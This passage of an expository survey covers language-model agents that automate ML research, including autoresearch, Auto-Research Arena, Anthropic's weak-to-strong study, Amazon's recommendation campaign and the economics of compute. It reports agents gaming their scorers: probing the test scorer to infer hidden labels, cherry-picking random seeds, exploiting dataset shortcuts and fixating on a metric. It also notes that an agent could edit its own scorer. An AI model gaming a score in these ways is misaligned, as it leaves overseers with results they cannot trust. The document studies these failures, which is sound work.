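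When a search method performs about as well as random search, it could mean that random search is good or that nearly every architecture in the space is good. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated these possibilities by sampling architectures at random without selecting the best. For each of eight search methods, they drew eight random architectures from the method's search space, trained them with its training recipe, and compared their average accuracy with that of eight architectures the method had found. Across five image datasets, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points.

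They then trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space in full. The average accuracy was 97.03%, the worst 96.18% and the best 97.56%. Replacing the set of operations with a deliberately clumsy one shifted the distribution by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy probably came from the hand-designed wiring between cells, which was the same in both cases. The training recipe mattered even more. Adding tricks common in recent papers, such as masking random patches of the training images or training for longer, raised accuracy by over three points. With every trick applied, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

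The records were real, but those that papers credited to a search algorithm often came from work people had done on the search space and the training recipe. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* suggests that researchers, after years of experiments on the same few benchmarks, had tuned the search spaces until random sampling did well in them. No method can gain much in a space where every design scores within a point and a half of every other, so these results don't show that search is useless. Such a space also leaves little room for designs that nobody had thought of.

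### Searching over programs

AutoML-Zero, which Real, Liang, So and Le at Google published in 2020, removed most of this hand-tuning. Its evolutionary search started with three empty functions, one to set up a model, one to predict and one to learn, and filled them with basic mathematical operations instead of layers. The search arrived at a small neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change. Nearly all programs in this space are useless, so random search did far worse here than evolution. This freedom had drawbacks. The search largely rediscovered known techniques, and the researchers had to score programs on very small image tasks to test enough of them.

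In a later Google project, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues searched for a better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They started from the widely used AdamW and found Lion. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, mixes it with the current one and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the same amount up or down. It needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. The researchers also worked on the programs after the search. They retested the candidates on progressively larger tasks, because programs that won on small tasks did not always win on large ones, and simplified the winning program by removing statements that had no effect.

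Both projects evolved programs by changing them at random, and most random changes break a program. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write the changes. In the version that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature*, people write a scoring function and a program skeleton with one function left open. The language model writes a new version of that function from a prompt containing some of the best versions so far. The computer runs and scores the new version, and good versions go into later prompts. FunSearch found a set of 512 points with no three on a line, in an eight-dimensional space where each coordinate can take only three values. The largest set known before had 496 points.

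AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor that Wei uses as his main example of search, can edit whole files of code. By Google's own figures, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide, and AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. A saving of that size on a frontier run is worth a lot of money. By Amdahl's law, the two Gemini figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

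Kernels are the easily verified work that Clark singled out. They are scored by their speed on the hardware where they will run, which is almost exactly what the engineers want. In architecture search, by contrast, researchers had to judge a design by a short training run on small images.

### When the search space is any code edit

In all this work, the computer produced the score automatically. People supplied the metric, a small task that stood in for the one they cared about, and the search space, which could be a list of filter widths or a function left open in a program. A language model that can edit the training code is less constrained by a predefined search space. It can add a kind of layer that nobody listed in advance, and its proposals draw on a great deal of published research.

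In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one such agent improve an unusual image model over roughly a hundred experiments in ten weeks. The model's attention compares feature channels instead of positions in the picture. The agent chose each change and wrote the code itself, working in a keep-or-discard loop. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change, which added a standard layer that the starting model lacked, accounted for 79.5% of the gain. The agent mostly selected and adapted known ideas, much as AutoML-Zero had rediscovered them.

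After 13 experiments, progress nearly stopped. Only six of the next 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent could in principle propose anything, but almost all its proposals in this first phase adjusted settings. The researchers then gave it access to published papers, told it to base its ideas on them, and explicitly allowed changes to the code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy went up by another 1.5 points. Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which of them mattered.

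Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-discard rule. If a new design needs three changes before it improves the score, and the first change lowers it, the rule discards that change. Methods that maintain a population of programs can keep a weaker variant for a while. The agent's habits also contributed. Late in the project, it noted that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on the same design. People changed the brief several times to get it to try different designs. At one point they supplied five example directions, all of which appeared in some form in its later experiments. The project was a single run of one agent on one problem, so another agent might behave differently.

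Open-ended editing also rules out the control that Yang and colleagues used, which was to measure how much the search added over architectures drawn at random from the search space. Random code edits can't serve as a similar baseline because nearly all of them would crash. A partial substitute is to let TPE tune the script's existing settings on the same budget, which at least shows how far a method with no knowledge of the literature would have got. An agent that may edit any file can also change how the score is computed, which is impossible in a search that only chooses settings such as filter width.

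## Language-model agents that run experiments against a metric

In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) put the scoring code in one file and told the agent to edit only another, to keep the agent from changing its own scorer. The project became the best-known example of a language model running a keep-or-discard loop, and other researchers have since built on it.

### How autoresearch works

Karpathy published autoresearch in March 2026 as a cut-down version of nanochat that trains on a single GPU. `prepare.py`, which stays fixed, downloads the data, trains the tokenizer and contains the evaluation code. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. A person writes only `program.md`, the agent's instructions in plain English. According to Fortune (2026), the instructions cover what the agent should do, what it must not change and when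 it should stop. A written rule forbids the agent from editing `prepare.py`, and Karpathy describes no technical barrier that enforces it.

Each experiment goes through the same steps:

1. The agent edits `train.py`.
2. The script trains a new model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation.
3. The evaluation code measures the model's BPB on the validation set.
4. If the BPB is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
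5. The agent picks another change and starts again.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Step 4 uses only one bit of each result, whether the score improved.

The time limit makes speed part of the score. If the agent adds a layer, the model may learn more from each batch of text, but each batch takes longer, so the model sees less text in five minutes. The loop keeps the layer only if the first effect outweighs the second. Karpathy chose a fixed time so that any two edits are comparable and so that the search finds the best model for the user's machine. However, people with different hardware can't compare results, because a faster GPU processes more text in the same time. Fixing the tokenizer avoids the problem that Schaeffer and Koyejo found with comparing BPB across vocabularies.

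### What the agents found

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports two sessions from March 2026 that both started at 0.9979 BPB. One reached 0.9773 in 89 experiments, and the other reached 0.9697 in 126, which takes about ten and a half hours at five minutes each. The agent in the longer session began by applying what the shorter one had found, so the two results aren't independent.

Most of the successful edits were modest. In the first chart Karpathy published, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments, and Garry's List shows that these 15 were mostly changes to settings.

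Karpathy then ran a private version on a 12-layer model. Fortune reports about 700 experiments in two days, with some 20 changes kept. When he applied these changes to a 24-layer model, the "time to GPT-2" fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to his notes on the nanochat *Leaderboard*. The leaderboard ranks training recipes by this measure, which is how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2's score on the CORE benchmark suite.

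This is better evidence than the five-minute scores, because the model was larger and CORE was not the metric the agent had optimised. Karpathy also trained the final version five times, and its average CORE score was 0.2690, above GPT-2's 0.2565. According to his notes, every improvement in this version came from the agent, but he decided how to turn them into a shorter run. He cut the training text from 9.5 tokens per weight to 8.7 and stopped there because the validation loss was only just below the previous record's.

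The leaderboard also shows how the agent's contribution compares with earlier work by people. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, recommends public leaderboards for such comparisons, although it counts the nanochat speed-ups as anecdotes. Earlier in 2026, lower-precision arithmetic had cut the time by 4%, a larger batch size by another 5%, and a new dataset by 27%. Together, the agent's 20 or so changes cut the time by more than either of the first two improvements, but by less than half as much as the third. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a contributor found the one that worked. An agent following the rules of the published autoresearch could not have found that dataset, because the training data are fixed in the file the agent must not edit.

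Some critics told Fortune that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search over settings and architectures that large companies have used for years. The early results partly support them, since an agent that mostly changes settings does what random search and TPE do. But Karpathy's agents also made changes that those methods could not. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) credits his search with two changes to the architecture, smear and backout. Smear mixes part of each token's representation into the next token's, and backout subtracts the output of an earlier layer shortly before the model makes its prediction.

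Neither idea was new. Both appear in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which lists techniques people developed for a similar speed contest, and Karpathy had told the agent to look to that contest for ideas. The agent adapted the two ideas to different code and tested whether they helped there. A method that only picks values from a list can't do this kind of work, which is much of what a junior researcher does.

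### Auto-Research Arena

To measure how much the language model adds, researchers can give a conventional method the same task and number of experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues set up TPE for Karpathy's task in a 2026 paper on whether language models can beat classical hyperparameter optimisation. Chen and colleagues later included TPE in a wider comparison with six harnesses. A harness is the software that organises a language model's work, for example by deciding how many versions of a program to keep and what the model sees of earlier results.

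Auto-Research Arena uses Karpathy's training code but changes the goal. The agent no longer has to lower the loss as far as possible. It has to use less of some resource while keeping the model good enough:

minimise Target(p), subject to BPB(p) < 1.05 and Resources(p) within set limits

Here p is the training program. Each of the nine targets has its own search. The targets include the number of weights, the time needed to reach the quality limit, and the memory a trained model needs to generate text. For example, the resource limits prevent an agent from shrinking the model by making training use far more resources. The starting program's BPB is slightly below 1.05, which leaves some room for changes that reduce quality a little.

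Each search had 100 experiments, including crashed runs, of up to ten minutes each on one GPU. Chen and colleagues ran all six harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and again with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They ran TPE once, alongside the Opus 5 group. The table shows six of the nine targets for that group, and lower values are better.

| Target | Starting program | TPE | Sequential search | Best result |
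|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Training tokens to reach the limit (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 152 |
| Training time to reach the limit (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |
| Calculations per training token (millions) | 239 | 100 | 57 | 52 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Memory per request while writing (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 | 1 |

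TPE came last overall. It could only choose values from a fixed list of settings, and many of the largest savings needed new code. To reduce the number of weights, for example, agents replaced the model's eight separate layers with one stored layer applied eight times, plus a few learned numbers to adjust its effect at each depth, which no existing setting could do. The result is good evidence that being free to edit code matters for these targets. It provides little evidence about whether a language model picks learning rates better than TPE does, because the two methods weren't choosing from the same options. TPE was also being used outside the task for which Ferreira and colleagues had designed it.

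The simple sequential search ranked second with both language models, ahead of most of the harnesses that coordinate several agents or maintain populations of programs. It is essentially autoresearch's loop, which works on one program and makes one change at a time, plus a record of earlier attempts, including failures. AutoScientists, a multi-agent harness, came first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra. It used an average of 85 of its 100 experiments with Opus 5 but 30 with Astra, so some of the difference between harnesses may be due to when they stop.

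In the Arena, sequential search found major structural changes with a keep-or-discard loop. This result also limits Safdar and Saadeldin's explanation that the keep-or-discard rule made their agent cautious. The Arena leaves room for major changes because a change can make the model's predictions somewhat worse and still count as progress, as long as it saves the target resource and stays under the quality limit.

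When Chen and colleagues repeated two of the searches with different quality limits, the agents used nearly all the quality loss each limit allowed. With the limit at 1.05, sequential search got the model down to 18.9 million weights in 30 runs and finished at 1.0497 BPB. With the limit at 2.0, it got down to 0.69 million weights and finished at 1.9963. Whoever sets the limit is therefore in effect choosing how bad the final model will be. The last row of the table suggests that 1.05 was lenient in at least one respect, since a model could meet it while storing only about a kilobyte of information about the text it had read so far.

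The agents' improvements also depended on the ten-minute limit. Chen and colleagues took six winning programs and trained each one for an hour without further changes. After 30 minutes, one reached 0.9593 BPB with 43% fewer training tokens than the starting program needed for the same score. At 60 minutes, all six were worse than the starting program, scoring between 0.9365 and 0.9765 BPB compared with its 0.9295. Some used learning-rate schedules suited to a short run, in which the rate dropped to almost zero after about 25 minutes, so the models nearly stopped learning.

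The ideas carried over better than the programs did. In a separate search with one-hour runs, an agent that could choose and adapt earlier discoveries from a library reached 0.9112 BPB with a model the same size as the starting program's. The baseline was the unimproved starting program, so some of the gain may have come from the new search rather than the library.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

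The autoresearch and Arena agents improved a training recipe, while the agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, worked on an open problem from AI alignment. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. The study, done partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, replaces the person with a small language model, the weak teacher. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to find a way to train a larger model, the strong student, to outperform the teacher.

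The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and s is the student's accuracy when it trains with the teacher's help. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Wen and colleagues call such a problem outcome-gradable, because a program can calculate a number that measures success.

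The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion, small enough for each training run to finish in under two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

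The agents' result is impressive, but it overstates their advantage over people. If both researchers worked eight-hour days, together they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers as they liked to the program that scored the test set. A fairer comparison would give a team of people the same freedom and 800 hours.

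The agents worked in separate sandboxes, where they could run code without affecting other systems, and shared findings through a forum. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and made slower progress. In smaller tests during development, agents did worse when more detailed guidance required them to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas written in advance.

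The agents also used more than the final score. If training fails because the weight updates become too large, a search that uses only the PGR may discard the whole idea. An agent can read the training log, find the cause, correct the settings and try again. The researchers recommend agents over evolutionary search for this reason, although they hadn't compared the two at full scale.

One method the agents found estimates from each example's features how likely the teacher is to be wrong, combines this estimate with the student's initial prediction, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. It then repeats the process with the improved student. This method reached a PGR of 0.78. Another method reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples where the teacher's label fits well with how the student internally groups similar texts. Several of the successful methods came from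 directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

### Unintended routes to a high score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a set of mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could score well by choosing it and ignoring the teacher. In a set of programming problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had probably written them.

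Agents also exploited the scoring system. The sandbox contained no correct labels for the test data, but agents could infer some of them by changing their predictions and watching how the score changed. They also trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Wen and colleagues hadn't foreseen any of this, and when they blocked one method, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

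These routes are a reason to doubt the 0.97, even though the chat task was chosen because it seemed hard to exploit. Because submissions were unlimited, the test set effectively served as a validation set. Unfamiliar test questions might not have revealed the problem either. In mathematics and programming, the shortcuts also worked on the harder or newer questions, because these had the same patterns.

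Tests on new tasks provide more convincing evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods that had succeeded on chat and applied them to the mathematics and programming data, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both, so at least one discovery was not specific to the chat data. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, probably because it relies on the student's initial guesses, which were much worse there.

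The researchers also tried the unreliable-witness method in Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4. The best version gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's initial judgement badly, because they asked it to choose between two replies immediately, without reasoning first. That may be right, but it is untested. They didn't try the best method there, so the trial isn't evidence against it.

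### The choices people made

In all three projects, people chose the metric and built the scorer before the agents started, and a single experiment took between five minutes and two hours. The same is true of the Anthropic task mentioned earlier, in which each new Claude model speeds up a small training program. This task's metric is better than the others in one respect, because it directly measures the speed that engineers want to improve. BPB after five minutes and PGR on a four-billion-weight student are proxies for results that researchers would have to measure separately.

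Short experiments and clear metrics make agents easier to compare, but such tasks may be unrepresentative. In a later post, METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. It also says that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. The human comparison for Anthropic's task covers only four to eight hours of work, so it does not show how close a team could get in a month to the 52-fold speed-up that Anthropic reports for Claude.

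The people running these projects also cared about qualities the metrics didn't measure. Under Karpathy's leaderboard rules, he may reject a faster recipe if it clutters the code, and a change must also work for models of other sizes. Wen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in production, where a method also has to run efficiently on the available hardware and fit existing systems. They think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing metrics that agents can improve without overfitting. For the chat task, that meant finding data with few exploitable patterns, removing the labels from the sandbox and setting aside two other tasks to check the results.

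## What each result costs in time and compute

Autoresearch, the Arena and the weak-to-strong study all relied on experiments that took two hours or less. The second premise of the checkable-work argument holds for experiments this short, because each score takes little time and compute to produce. It holds less well for experiments on models close to the ones companies sell.

### From five minutes to four months

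Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The last row of the table uses values from the middle of those ranges, and every row uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The experiment in the third row is roughly the size of the larger ones in the Amazon project below.

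| Experiment | Cost of one result | Results for $1 million | Results in 30 days, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on one GPU | $0.17 | 6 million | 8,640 |
| 1.8 hours on eight GPUs (nanochat's GPT-2 run) | $29 | 35,000 | 400 |
| 14 hours on eight GPUs | $224 | 4,500 | 51 |
| 120 days on 60,000 GPUs (frontier run) | $346 million | 0.3% of one | A quarter of one |

A keep-or-discard loop with five-minute runs uses about $1,440 of GPU time a month, so it would take 58 years to spend $1 million. Time limits the loop long before money does, because each experiment starts from the result of the last. With 14-hour runs, the loop gets 51 results a month, about half as many as autoresearch gets in a night. At frontier scale there is no loop, because the company gets only one score after four months. A second run to find out what one setting contributed would cost another $346 million.

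### Amazon's twelve-week campaign

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes running Karpathy's loop on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. The campaign lasted twelve weeks and took more than 220 experiments.

The compute-heavy system learns an embedding for each of tens of millions of books. Each embedding is a list of 128 numbers that places similar books near each other. The metric, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books nearest to one they bought. The agents ran more than 60 experiments, each of which took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

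The system that needs less compute gives each book a code with several levels. Books that share the first level form a broad group, and books that share more levels form narrower ones. The metric, weighted coherence, is 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3, where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of books within groups at the first three levels. Each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU, and the agent ran more than 150.

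One experiment on the expensive system cost about 760 times as much as one on the cheap system. Going by the midpoints, longer training accounts for a factor of about 30, and using more GPUs, and more expensive ones, accounts for the rest.

Both systems did much better than the versions engineers had tuned by hand. Recall@6 rose from 3.79% to 6.90% in the first system, a factor of 1.82, and weighted coherence rose from 0.348 to 0.735 in the second, a factor of 2.1. The 6.90% comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline. The second system's baseline was weaker because engineers had spent only two or three days on it, compared with four weeks on the first. Chandran and colleagues hadn't yet tested whether either gain carries over to customer behavior on the site.

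The metric did not capture one useful result. The hand-tuned embeddings covered only the 17% of books that had purchase data. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and added a way to place the remaining books by their text.

Five kinds of failure also recurred in the campaign. Chandran and colleagues counted them in different units, so the rows aren't comparable. A session here is a series of experiments that one agent or team of agents runs.

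| Failure | Expensive system | Cheap system |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fragility: crashes, timeouts and faulty set-ups | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst session |
| Memory decay: repeating experiments that had already failed | About 5 cases | At least 6 cases |
| Stagnation: small changes with no real effect | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments |
| Cost asymmetry: choosing experiments without weighing their cost | No count | 10 experiments on one fruitless idea |
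| Metric fixation: raising the metric at the expense of its purpose | Not applicable, with only one metric | None of 15 sessions met all three usability targets |

In the worst session on the cheap system, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluation program timed out, and the failures stopped only when a person intervened. Memory decay persisted even though the agent's instructions included a warning that training for 100 epochs didn't work and shouldn't be tried again. In a case of metric fixation, the agent found that a larger set of codes raised coherence by splitting the books into ever smaller groups. Many of the deepest groups then held a single book, which made them useless for browsing.

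Chandran and colleagues attribute these failures to production scale. But all five also occurred on their single-GPU system, in experiments of about half an hour, which is some evidence against this explanation. Scale clearly affects how much time and compute a failure wastes. At average length, the 18% of experiments that failed on the multi-GPU system would take up about 150 hours on several GPUs, while the 11 timeouts on the single-GPU system would take up about five hours on one.

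On the resource-intensive system, the engineers added two more agents to reduce waste. One rewrites each training script before it runs, and the other suggests a new direction when progress stalls. A single agent had stalled at 4.17%. The best score rose to 5.48% with the first addition and 6.90% with the second. The engineers made these changes one after the other rather than comparing them side by side, so some of the gain may have come from running more experiments.

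### Cheap thinking and expensive experiments

Suppose an agent needs an hour to plan a change and write the code. If the training run takes five minutes, an agent that does this work 100 times faster cuts the cycle from 65 minutes to under six. If the run takes 14 hours, the same speedup cuts the cycle from 15 hours to just over 14. A company can run 100 agents in parallel, but their experiments need 100 times as many GPUs.

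The agents also run on GPUs, which are then unavailable for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

Companies already spend heavily on compute before they train the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024. The shares were 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

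The remainder is an upper limit on what experiments cost, because it also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments also tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is lower than their share of the spending. OpenAI's remainder of about $4.5 billion would pay for 27 billion five-minute runs, though most of the money presumably went on far larger work.

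### Whether compute limits a speed-up

Economists put the question in terms of how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort:

F = (γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is thinking by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements and p is negative, so as L grows, Lᵖ shrinks towards zero and F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/p) × K.

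That ceiling can still be very high. With equal weights, and with K, L and F all set to 1 today, unlimited thinking doubles research effort if σ is 0.5, multiplies it by 32 if σ is 0.83 (p = −0.2), and multiplies it by 512 if σ is 0.9. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 note from the research organisation Forethought, gives a factor of about 30 for p = −0.2. So if compute and thinking are complements, this formula rules out unlimited acceleration on fixed compute but still allows a very large speed-up.

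Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and a larger shift towards compute in response implies a higher σ. The 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes staff and compute strong substitutes.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest flagship model. The relevant measure is then the number of these experiments a company can run, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. With this measure, the same data gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

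The data aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. The exact fraction matters less than whether it changed over time, and there is evidence that it can change. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

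Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating if staff and compute stayed the same. In their model, it can if

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of AI capability) × (capability gain per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

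For comparison, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9% per point (ln(4)/16). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Productivity on people's tasks also overstates the gain to research as a whole, because research also needs experiments. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

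Their model includes experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, but they consider the evidence inconclusive on how strong that bottleneck is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which appeared a month later, leaves the question to future work. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments more than further models. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper substitute would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

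### Getting more out of the same compute

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above 1, progress speeds up once AI does the research. Historical data suggested a range of 1 to 4, but computing power was growing throughout that period. Forethought therefore lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for constant hardware, which means progress may or may not speed up.

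Researchers could get more out of the compute they have. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Abundant AI labour could also remove bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully, replace large runs with small ones, and watch every run and stop it once the answer is clear. Successive halving already stops runs early by a mechanical rule.

Researchers disagree widely about how much this would save. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company's work being done by 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They thought this 900-fold increase in labour might make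 progress 2 to 20 times faster overall. The table gives their estimates for single improvements. The first three columns cover the experimental part of a project, and the last covers the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 2 | 1.5–2x | Less than bugs | More than bugs | About the same as bugs |
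| 3 | 2–5x | 2–4x | 10x | 10–100x |
| 4 | 2–5x | 2–5x | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 1.05x | 1.1–1.15x | 1.15–1.2x | 1.05x |

If the gains in the first three columns multiply, experiments would go about 1.6 times faster by researcher 1's estimates and at least 40 times faster by researcher 3's. The sample was small, just five people from the interviewers' own network, and they were guessing about a situation nobody had seen.

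The Amazon campaign provides some evidence on two of these improvements. On its first run, the script-checking agent fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have left an eight-GPU job running on a single GPU for over ten hours. The agent that suggests new directions advised another agent, in a few sentences, to stop refining the model and give it better information about which books people buy together. Recall@6 then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over three experiments that took 9 to 19 hours each.

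Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps less if the models being developed keep growing. Whitfill and Wu point out that when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a fixed size, but it may also train a flagship model that is effectively twice as large. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the flagship, the company can run only as many as before. Using smaller experiments avoids this only if they rank ideas in the same order as large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

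Long training runs are a separate limit, and Forethought proposes using part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. The company would give up some capability in each model to get the next one sooner.

Spending more money can also relax the limit. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that sum also has to cover serving customers.

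Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing architectures. Some of this easily checked work has limited room for improvement. A kernel that already uses half of what the hardware can deliver can at most double in speed, however many five-minute tests an agent runs.

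## Whether small experiments predict large ones

Cheap experiments almost always use small models. A company can't try every idea on its next flagship model, so it tries them on models hundreds or thousands of times smaller and assumes the results carry over. The fourth premise of the checkable-work argument, that the number tracks what researchers want at the scale they care about, depends on this assumption. The changes Karpathy's agent made to a 12-layer model still worked on a 24-layer one, but flagship models are far larger than either.

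Researchers use small experiments to predict large ones either by measuring models at several small sizes and extending the trend, or by ranking the options at one small size and choosing the best.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models get more parameters (this literature's word for weights), more data or more compute. Some of the trends held over seven orders of magnitude. Most researchers now use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised:

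L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal model, which still couldn't predict the next word with certainty. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020) calls it the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has about half the size penalty and the same data penalty.

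To fit the formula, researchers train models of several sizes on several amounts of text and record the best loss for each combination. A program then finds the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula closest to those losses. Researchers extrapolate by putting larger values of N and D into the fitted formula. This can work well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

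The formula also shows how to spend a budget. Training takes about 6ND calculations, so with fixed compute C, a larger model has to train on less text. The best size grows as

N ∝ Cᵃ, where a = β/(α + β)

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

### Good fits and a wrong answer

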